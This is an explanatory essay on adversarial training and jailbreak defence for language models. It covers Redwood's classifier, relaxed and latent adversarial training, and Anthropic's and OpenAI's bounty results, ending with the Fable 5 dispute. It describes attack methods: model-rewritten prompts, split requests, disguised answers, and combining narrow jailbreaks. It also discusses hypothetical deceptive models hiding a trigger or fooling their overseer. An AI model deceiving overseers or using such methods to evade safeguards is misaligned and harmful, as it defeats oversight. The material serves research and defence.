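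The researchers put more weight on their execution. Besides the problems already described, they had trained GPT-Neo on only the first part of an alphabetical archive, which contained many stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. dmz concludes that nobody should expect easy robustness in a difficult setting "while making lots of mistakes", and adds that the project gives little evidence about what a better team effort could achieve on a more manageable task.

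Both readings have some merit. It's easy to call an ambitious project hopeless after it has failed, and people could have said the same about some projects that worked. Redwood's experiment had so many known flaws that it isn't good evidence that unrestricted robustness is impossible. It also combined two difficulties, since attackers could write anything and only people could recognise a failure, and the result can't show which mattered more.

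Attacks still got through in two later, more informative experiments, even though a program could check every answer in the "purple" test, and Wang, Hughes and colleagues used much more capable models and a narrower harm. Better execution would probably have improved Redwood's classifier, but these results suggest that a determined attacker could still have found failures.

This gives some support to people who want to start with restricted attackers. Redwood spent months collecting labels and still couldn't tell whether its classifier had learned about injuries or about its attackers' style. Automatic scoring would have let the researchers test such explanations much faster. But as "purple" shows, they could have used automatic scoring without restricting what attackers wrote.

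### What became of the simpler tasks

Redwood drew the same conclusion and decided to move to tasks that a program could check, while still letting attackers use any input. When a reader asked why the injury project was over, dmz answered that the team could learn faster from toy problems. Changing the definition of injury and training GPT-Neo directly would have meant starting again anyway.

The team hoped to learn whether training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones, and how often the model needs retraining. It also planned to try simple forms of relaxed adversarial training, which doesn't require anyone to find a complete bad input. By August 2022 it had trained some small models on such tasks. Colleagues studying these models' internals had used their findings to produce a few attacks, but Ziegler described the results as very preliminary.

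Redwood tried several of these simpler settings but doesn't seem to have published any results, though the later "purple" test is close to what the team had planned. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, which "didn't go anywhere". They then spent much of 2022 trying to understand how small language models work. In the first half of 2023 they mostly looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give researchers an advantage. After that they turned to what an AI company should do to reduce the risk of a takeover if it had to build very powerful systems soon.

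## The case for training against more than real inputs

Redwood's contractors could describe any event, but they had to do it in writing. Relaxed adversarial training, whose theory Redwood later worked on, removes this requirement. Developers search for failures using things no user could type, such as a description of a future situation or a direct change to the numbers inside the model.

Training against more than real inputs simplifies the problem in the opposite way from the norm ball. The subset argument is about a set $S$ inside $R$, the inputs that real attackers may send. Suppose instead that a set $T$ contains everything in $R$ and more. A model that never fails on $T$ never fails on a real input, but a failure on $T$ may not matter, because perhaps no real input can cause it.

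| Set used for the test | If the model fails | If the model never fails |
|---|---|---|
| $S$, smaller than $R$ | Real attackers can cause the failure too | Other real inputs may still cause failures |
| $T$, larger than $R$ | Perhaps no real input can cause the failure | No real input can cause a failure |

Lift inspectors use the same logic as the bottom row. They can't test every group of ten passengers, so they load the lift with more than any ten people would weigh. If the lift holds, it can carry any such group. If it doesn't, they still don't know whether ten real people would be too heavy. The test weight also needs a limit, because any lift will fail under enough weight.

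### A trigger that nobody can produce

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It addresses the worry that a model might behave well throughout training and then do something terrible when it receives a particular input after release. Developers can't train on that input if they can't produce it, for example because it depends on details of the future.

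Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A deceptive model could behave well unless its input contained both primes. Nobody knew them when Hubinger wrote, but someone will probably publish them one day.

It's easier to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find 83 and 97 from 8,051. With RSA-2048, a computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but a random guess at one of the primes has less than a one in $10^{300}$ chance of being right. If a model misbehaved only when it saw those factors, Redwood's contractors could have attacked it for the rest of their lives without triggering the misbehavior, and adversarial training would have had no failures to train on.

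*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the simpler example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can easily type a false date, but they may not be able to fake everything else that would reveal the year.

Relaxed adversarial training lets the attacker describe a bad input instead of producing it. Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "an input that contains two factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors.

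Nobody can run the model on a description, so an overseer must work out what the model would do. In this case, the overseer might look inside the model and find a part that multiplies numbers from the input and compares the result with RSA-2048. If a match would lead to harmful behaviour, training penalises the model, even though it has never misbehaved.

### What the overseer has to judge

Christiano wants pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without too much difficulty, and an attacker must be able to find one that exposes a bad model. The RSA-2048 description seems fair by this standard, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" doesn't, because it assumes the failure it is supposed to test for.

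Hubinger prefers to allow almost any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. For each description $\alpha$, the overseer estimates the chance that a matching input will turn up after release, and the chance that the model would then behave unacceptably. The worst product of the two approximates the overall risk:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

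Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will see the factors of RSA-2048, and a 99% chance that it would then misbehave. The overall chance of misbehaviour in this case is 9.9%, which is far too high if the result would be a catastrophe. For the unfair description, the model misbehaves on every matching input by definition, but the chance that such an input turns up should be close to zero if the model is safe. Accounting for that chance means the description doesn't rule out every model, but the description still doesn't help much, because the overseer has to work out whether any matching input is likely.

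The overseer can't get these estimates from testing alone, because they require predicting how people will use the model and understanding its behaviour on inputs that nobody can run. The definition of "unacceptable" makes this somewhat easier by excluding honest mistakes. Redwood's researchers later wanted a similar definition for injuries.

Hubinger's overseer would be a more capable system built partly from the model itself, such as a person who can consult the model. A deceptive model could then help to approve itself. Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an older version of the model that people already trust, and checking often enough that the new version never becomes able to fool the old one.

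An overseer who starts out unsure can reject any model whose workings remain hidden, so a bad model doesn't pass just because nobody understands it. Approving a good model is much harder, because developers would need one that is useful, reasonably easy to train and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident that it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and thinks the proposal has little chance without much better ways to see inside models.

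The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* quote Christiano's reason for some optimism. A model needs intelligence to carry out a harmful plan, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of the model that are active during training. The parts needed for the plan should therefore be active then, and an overseer could examine them. The RSA-2048 model, for example, would have to keep checking its inputs for the factors.

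But Christiano also warns that training against every failure an overseer can understand might remove only those failures and leave the rest. A model could then pass its checks because its faults had become harder to see. This seems like a serious problem for any method that uses the same tool to train a model and to check it.

### Changing the numbers behind the words

In the practical versions of this idea, a computer searches for failures among states that text can't produce, without an overseer. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) connects relaxed adversarial training with this kind of search.

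A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but suppose they have two, with "cat" at (1.0, 0.2) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6). There may be no token at (0.9, 0.4), halfway between them, so nobody could type that point, but the model can still process it. An attacker who is allowed to use such points can follow a gradient in small steps, as attackers do with the pixels of an image, instead of trying one token after another.

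Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to train models to refuse harmful requests. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The computer takes ten steps to find a change to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer likely:

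$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token } i}{\arg\max}\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to an answer, and $\delta_i$ is the change to token $i$. The computer then adjusts the weights to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely, despite the change. It also trains on ordinary conversations, with prompts $x_u$ and answers $y_u$, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything:

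$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*})-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{*})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. In the example with two numbers, this would let the attacker move "cat" at most about 0.1, while "dog" is about 0.45 away.

Training against changes to the embeddings takes much less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for nonsense text to add to each request. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to find one attack, compared with 20 for a change to the embeddings. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

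"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports tests of five open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, against text attacks that weren't used in training. In one attack, PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against the paper's version of Zephyr, compared with 40% against a version trained with R2D2. Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini remained vulnerable to PAIR, but a variant of the paper's training method that keeps the model close to its original behaviour stopped every attack tried on Phi-3-mini.

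However, each result is based on only 40 harmful requests, so an attack that never succeeded in the test could still have a true success rate of about 7%. But the changes to the embeddings seem to have caused the improvement, because the same training without them did not make a model more robust.

In these results, robustness to one kind of attack carried over to another, which the superset argument doesn't explain. The changes used in training kept the same number of tokens and barely moved each one, so they didn't include nonsense added to the end of a request, let alone a complete rewrite. This carryover is useful but isn't guaranteed.

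Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that their trained models, like the R2D2 model, refused requests phrased as commands, the usual style in the training data, but answered harmful requests phrased as polite questions. A training set that contained every real input would have included the polite ones too.

Later work has mostly tried to improve this kind of training or explain why it works. *MixAT* (2025) combines changes to embeddings with real text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) credits MixAT with better robustness at a similar running time. That improvement makes sense if training on changes to embeddings misses weaknesses that training on real text can address.

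The same 2026 paper describes a finding by Fu and colleagues that training a model on adversarial text added to the end of a prompt can protect it against quadratically longer additions. For example, if training on 10 tokens protected a model against 100, training on 20 would protect it against about 400. A developer might therefore be able to stop long attacks by training on short ones, at least if they are of the same kind.

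*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses the theory of how models learn a task from examples in the prompt to try to explain why training against changes to embeddings helps against real prompts. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents changes to embeddings as a way to avoid the heavy computation of searching for text attacks. Saving computation is a good reason to use them, but a much more modest one than safety on every real input.

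### Changing the model's internal state

A model processes its input in layers, and the attacker can also change the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) argues that these numbers represent concepts more compactly than the input does. If so, an attacker who changes them might find a failure that is hard to trigger with real inputs.

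Let $f_{\theta_1}$ be the part of the model before the change and $g_{\theta_2}$ the part after it. For inputs $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, but it alters the model's internal state instead of its input. Some of the resulting states are ones that no real input could produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because it might help guard against failures that developers can't find by searching real inputs.

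They first tested the method on an image classifier, using 18 kinds of attack left out of training. They trained versions with different limits and compared the best combinations of accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures. By this measure, the method improved results 68% more than training on changed pixels did.

They then trained a classifier on ordinary snippets from Redwood's injury data and tested it on snippets that Redwood's contractors had written to fool classifiers. Changing internal states did little to help against these attacks, improving the combined measure only about 1% more than changing embeddings did.

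The most relevant tests involved trojans, hidden triggers planted in a model through its training data. A trojan resembles the RSA-2048 trigger, except that the researchers know what it is and can check whether training removed it. In two experiments with different training data, they planted the same eight trojans in the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, then trained it on examples without the triggers. Changing internal states removed the trojans better in one experiment, and changing embeddings did better in the other. With some settings, both methods made a trojan more entrenched.

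These mixed results are a problem because hidden triggers are the main reason to want relaxed adversarial training. If the method can strengthen a trigger, developers who don't know the trigger can't easily tell whether they have made the model safer. The experiments also didn't cover jailbreaks or any model larger than Llama-2-7b-chat.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the changes at particular harmful behaviours. This should work better against misuse, since developers usually know which behaviours they want to prevent. It may help less with a hidden failure they haven't thought of.

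### Why the change needs a limit

If an attacker could change a model's internal state without limit, it could replace the state produced by a harmless question with the state from which the model would write a harmful answer. Any model that can write the harmful text would fail this test, so the only models that could pass would be too limited to be useful.

Limiting the attacker solves this problem but may exclude the internal state that causes the failure. Suppose the RSA-2048 model has an internal signal that is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 when the input contains the factors, and that it misbehaves whenever the signal is above 0.5. An attacker allowed to change the signal by up to 0.6 will find the failure, but one limited to 0.3 will miss it. Another model could behave identically but have a signal that rises to 10 and a threshold of 5, for which a limit of 0.6 would be far too small.

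Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a change is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. They tried adjusting the limit on size for the different ranges of the internal numbers, but found no clear difference in the results. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger limits made a model more robust but less useful, and some of their models were highly robust and useless.

Limiting the attacker also breaks the argument that made the method attractive, that the states real inputs can cause are a subset of the states the attacker can try. A model that passes may therefore still fail on a real input. The attacker can still try states that no real input can cause, so a model that fails may be safe in practice. With a norm ball around an image, the subset argument usually still applies.

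Casper and colleagues reply that they change a model's internal state only as a form of training, to help it handle real inputs that developers didn't foresee. They aren't trying to stop attackers who can make such changes themselves. This is a fair reply, since training on unrealistic attacks can still prepare a model for real ones. But accepting it means giving up the promise of safety on every real input, so the method must be shown to work against real attacks, like any other defence.

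In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center aims to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a model would cause a catastrophe only if 20 internal features were active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate without having to see the catastrophe happen.

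Impossible states also cause problems here. In a variation on one of the center's examples, a model computes the same yes-or-no value twice and does something catastrophic only if the two results differ. They never differ, so the true chance of catastrophe is zero, but an estimator that treats the results as separate coin flips would put it at 50%. If the estimator is limited to states that real inputs can cause, its estimate must be zero unless a catastrophic input exists, and finding out whether one exists may be impractical.

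The center replies that even rough estimates could distinguish harmful models from harmless ones, because a model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe should do so far more often than a harmless model does by accident. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the larger aim of understanding a model's algorithms during training and flagging deception. But when the center set out the estimation method, its experiments hadn't yet beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that draws extra samples where failures seem likely and corrects for the oversampling. The experiments Hilton presented in 2025 used language models with only one to four layers.

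## The case for counting only universal jailbreaks

Companies that sell access to language models can't wait for a way to rule out every failure. Anthropic and OpenAI let test attackers type whatever they like but reserve their biggest prizes for universal jailbreaks. If an attacker gets a single dangerous answer, the companies may fix the flaw that allowed it, but they don't conclude that the safeguards have failed.

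Under the bird-or-bicycle rules, a defender lost after one mistake. The companies use a much easier standard because they think that a person who wants to cause a catastrophe needs a lot of help, and that one answer rarely provides it.

### Why one answer may not be enough

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains the fullest version of this reasoning. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for the protections it puts on models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After consulting outside experts, Anthropic expects the most worrying projects to take weeks to months. A non-expert would need dozens of answers along the way, so they would need a jailbreak that keeps working.

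Suppose a project needs 40 answers, and the attacker gets one try at each. A jailbreak that works on 98% of questions will produce all 40 answers about 45% of the time. One that works on 80% of questions will do so about one time in 7,500. Real attackers can usually try again, so the gap is smaller in practice, but an unreliable jailbreak still wastes a lot of their time.

The answers also have to be right. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. A beginner who gets a mixture of right and wrong instructions may not be able to tell them apart.

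Anthropic therefore concentrates on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work on most questions in a domain and produce answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's. When the company first committed to the ASL-3 standard, such jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. It aimed to change that, a much more modest goal than stopping every harmful answer.

### What counts as universal

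The exact criteria vary between tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) sets out the rules of Anthropic's first bounty and of a later public test, and Anthropic (2025) announced another bounty that May. OpenAI set out its rules for biology in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and a July announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

| Test | What the attacker must do | Top prize |
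|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | Get detailed answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak | $15,000 |
| Anthropic's public test, February 2025 | Get detailed answers to all eight questions with one strategy | $20,000 |
| Anthropic's bounty, May 2025 | Consistently bypass the safeguards across many topics | $25,000 |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Get detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain | $26,000 |
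| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Get all ten answers with one prompt, starting from a clean chat | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Get all five answers with one prompt, from a clean chat, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Defeat a set biology challenge with a universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

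OpenAI has usually asked for one universal prompt, while Anthropic asks for one strategy that an attacker may adapt to each question. A method that needs a little rewording each time could win Anthropic's top prize but not OpenAI's. Real attackers don't mind rewording, so Anthropic's version seems to reflect the real threat better.

Anthropic's own criteria don't quite match, either. A strategy that got seven of the eight answers would have failed the public test, but it could count as a highly effective universal jailbreak under the ASL-3 report, which requires only most of the answers. For someone planning a weapon, seven good answers out of eight could be nearly as useful as eight.

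The number of questions matters too. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently, it will get all ten answers about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time. OpenAI's move from ten questions to five may have made the challenge easier for attackers, unless the new questions are harder. The rule against setting off moderation makes the challenge harder, but it is realistic if OpenAI would notice when a user set off moderation and stop them.

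### Training a classifier from written rules

The safeguards in Anthropic's tests are mostly *constitutional classifiers*. Their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

Anthropic uses Claude to write many prompts and answers for each category on the list. The company then varies them, for example by translating them into other languages or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers. The training data also includes harmless questions from a contractor, because otherwise the classifiers might learn to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

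Unlike Redwood, Anthropic doesn't have to pay people to label most of its training data, because Claude writes each example to fit a category. This makes it cheap to retrain the classifiers when someone reports a new jailbreak. But the method can only imitate attacks that someone has already thought of, and Claude may sometimes write an example that doesn't fit its category.

Anthropic tested an updated version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The system also refused 0.38 percentage points more of the harmless requests, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

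### One test, three results

People are better than automatic attacks at finding new tricks, so the bounties are a more serious test. The first bounty tested an early prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

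In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the test and held over 300,000 chats with the model. For five days nobody got all eight answers, and then four participants did. How badly the safeguards failed depends on the definition of success:

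| What counts as a successful attack | Number of participants who succeeded |
|---|---|
| At least one answer | 339 |
| All eight answers, by any means | 4 |
| All eight answers with one strategy | 1, plus a borderline case |

The borderline participant had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the last question, and changed the method considerably for some of the other questions. The remaining two participants also got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic decided that their jailbreaks weren't universal. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

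According to Anthropic, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. That is far longer than it takes to copy a jailbreak from a website. The test was also easier than real misuse. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have updated them or investigated suspicious users. But the company planned to use smaller classifiers in its products and to refuse fewer harmless requests, both of which could make attacks easier.

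The single universal jailbreak doesn't mean that the publicly tested system was weaker than the prototype. Suppose that attackers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, and that every hour is equally likely to produce one. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be

$$e^{-3000/3700}\approx 44\%$$

So the prototype could easily have been no stronger, just luckier. A few skilled people find most of the jailbreaks, so hours aren't really interchangeable, which makes a result of zero even harder to interpret. Universal jailbreaks are so rare that companies learn little about whether their safeguards are improving if they count nothing else.

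### A cheaper second generation

Anthropic found two kinds of attack that the first classifiers often missed. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer. A disguised answer may look harmless without the question, and the original system checked the two separately.

Anthropic therefore built a classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. This cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. To save money, the company added a first check that needs much less computation. It uses the model's internal state, which has to be calculated anyway, and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flagged exchange is checked again rather than refused.

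The final system increases computation by only about 1%. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the original classifiers did.

In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new classifiers and no universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, if testers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of progress. The single high-risk vulnerability is better evidence, because Anthropic reports that this was the lowest rate of any method it had tested.

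### Results for current models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Testers from the company, the US and British governments and several outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. By June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. Anthropic has since changed the model's biology classifier and reports that it now blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

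SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on December 2, 2026, describes the most recent outside test of a leading model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's model with and without its classifiers. One task was to get the model's help with evading biological screening. The model refused every request when all its safeguards were on. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, although earlier models had refused such requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on the task.

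This is a good argument for several layers of protection, since the classifiers would have hidden the change in the model from ordinary users. But these requests were a fixed set, so the result can't show how long someone would take to find a universal jailbreak.

Narrower attacks remain common. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five messages, with success rates of up to 88%. Under the developers' standard of counting only universal jailbreaks, such results don't necessarily mean that the safeguards have failed. In June 2026, whether this distinction is sensible or merely convenient for developers became a matter of national policy.

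### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A small group of trusted organisations got Mythos, while the public got Fable, which had classifiers intended to block dangerous hacking.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the treasury secretary. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company was first given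 a 90-minute deadline, with no earlier warning. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company called the finding a "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release anything new.

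Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If so, the jailbreak was broad.

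The government also had a reason to treat Fable differently from its competitors. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an official who said that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability. A flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is more dangerous. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

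The two sides even disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Sacks said it did, and a senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused and that officials had given it no details in their first call.

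Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity company, read a copy of Amazon's findings that Anthropic showed her. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports her description of the prompts as the kind that people defending computer systems need. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government never published its order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time, so outsiders couldn't check its account as easily as Anthropic's.

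### A cheap watch from an open vault

When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned this code. But the company also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

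This is strong evidence that what Amazon got out of Fable was not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about what Amazon could have got. Amazon may have tried the technique on easy vulnerabilities, which weaker models could find too. A better test would use the same technique to look for flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it described was with the results in Amazon's report.

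The government's reaction still looks excessive if its only evidence was Amazon's report. Officials could have asked for this better test before forcing the models offline, especially when weaker models with the same abilities stayed on the market. But they had to decide quickly about a model that was already in public use, and they had little reason to accept that a jailbreak was harmless just because the developer called it narrow.

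The repairs took longer than Anthropic wanted. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that the government ran its own tests, and that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic reports that researchers from the center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a system can be very strong in general and still have a specific weakness that officials want fixed.

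Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. These interruptions are probably the best practical argument for the developers' approach. If a company has to block every narrow jailbreak as soon as someone finds it, the model may gradually become useless to people who fix software.

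### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic attributes part of the confusion to the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe jailbreaks are. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin, and it distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A *minor* jailbreak gets through this margin but doesn't reach anything clearly harmful. Anthropic classified the reported jailbreaks of Fable as minor. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

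In July, Anthropic published a draft of a more detailed scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
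- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn about it.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic gives Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, as one example. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would score zero.

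The draft makes universality only one part of severity. This improves on asking whether a jailbreak is narrow, because in the Fable dispute "narrow" covered two separate claims by Anthropic, that the technique worked on few tasks and that it gave attackers nothing new. The second claim matters more, because even a technique that worked on every task would be harmless if it only matched a free tool. A technique that found just one unknown flaw could be a disaster if most of the world's servers had that flaw.

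Anthropic allows for the second possibility by letting reviewers raise a score above the calculated level, but not lower it below that level. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough on its own, because nobody can fix the vulnerability soon, or because the jailbreak is much worse when combined with others.

The scale wouldn't have settled the June dispute by itself, because officials and Anthropic would still have had to agree on a test of what Amazon's technique could do. But it would have focused them on the right question. If weaker models could do everything the technique unlocked, the capability gain was zero or close to it, and so was the severity. If the technique unlocked Mythos's full abilities, it would have scored very high.

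### When a few answers are enough

The weeks-to-months argument was made for weapons that are hard to build. It applies much less clearly to hacking, because an attacker who learns of one serious flaw may not need further advice.

Even for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a good plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. The company "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis. It thinks people with weeks to spend would benefit much more from ongoing advice, and that its classifiers would give some protection either way. The first claim is plausible, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that nobody can ask about in advance. But Anthropic admits it is not confident about how likely the shorter route is.

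An attacker may also be able to save up questions for days when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that could mean 6 to 12 days of access, and a person can ask dozens of questions in a day. Limiting access to occasional days therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker needs answers immediately, or that the available jailbreaks make the answers worse.

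The public test gives a rough idea of how long an attacker would need without a ready-made jailbreak. Even participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the eighth. At three hours per answer, 40 answers would take 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. That would put off most people, but perhaps not someone already prepared to spend months on a weapon. A real attacker would have no automatic grader and might lose their account, so the work could take much longer.

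### Combining narrow jailbreaks

An attacker doesn't have to get every answer in the same way. Suppose that each jailbreak works on a share $q$ of the questions, and that the jailbreaks fail independently. With $m$ of them, the attacker can expect to get answers to a share

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

of the questions. If each one works on 30% of questions, five would cover about 83% and ten about 97%, although none of them comes close to being universal. In reality, jailbreaks often fail on the same difficult questions. In the extreme case, all ten work on the same 30%, and having more of them doesn't help at all.

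Counting only universal jailbreaks would leave out two participants in the public test who got all eight answers with jailbreaks that Anthropic didn't consider universal. Someone making a weapon wouldn't care whether the answers came from one strategy or several. OpenAI partly recognised this in 2025, when it offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. The rules for GPT-5.5 no longer list that prize, though OpenAI may still pay smaller amounts for partial success.

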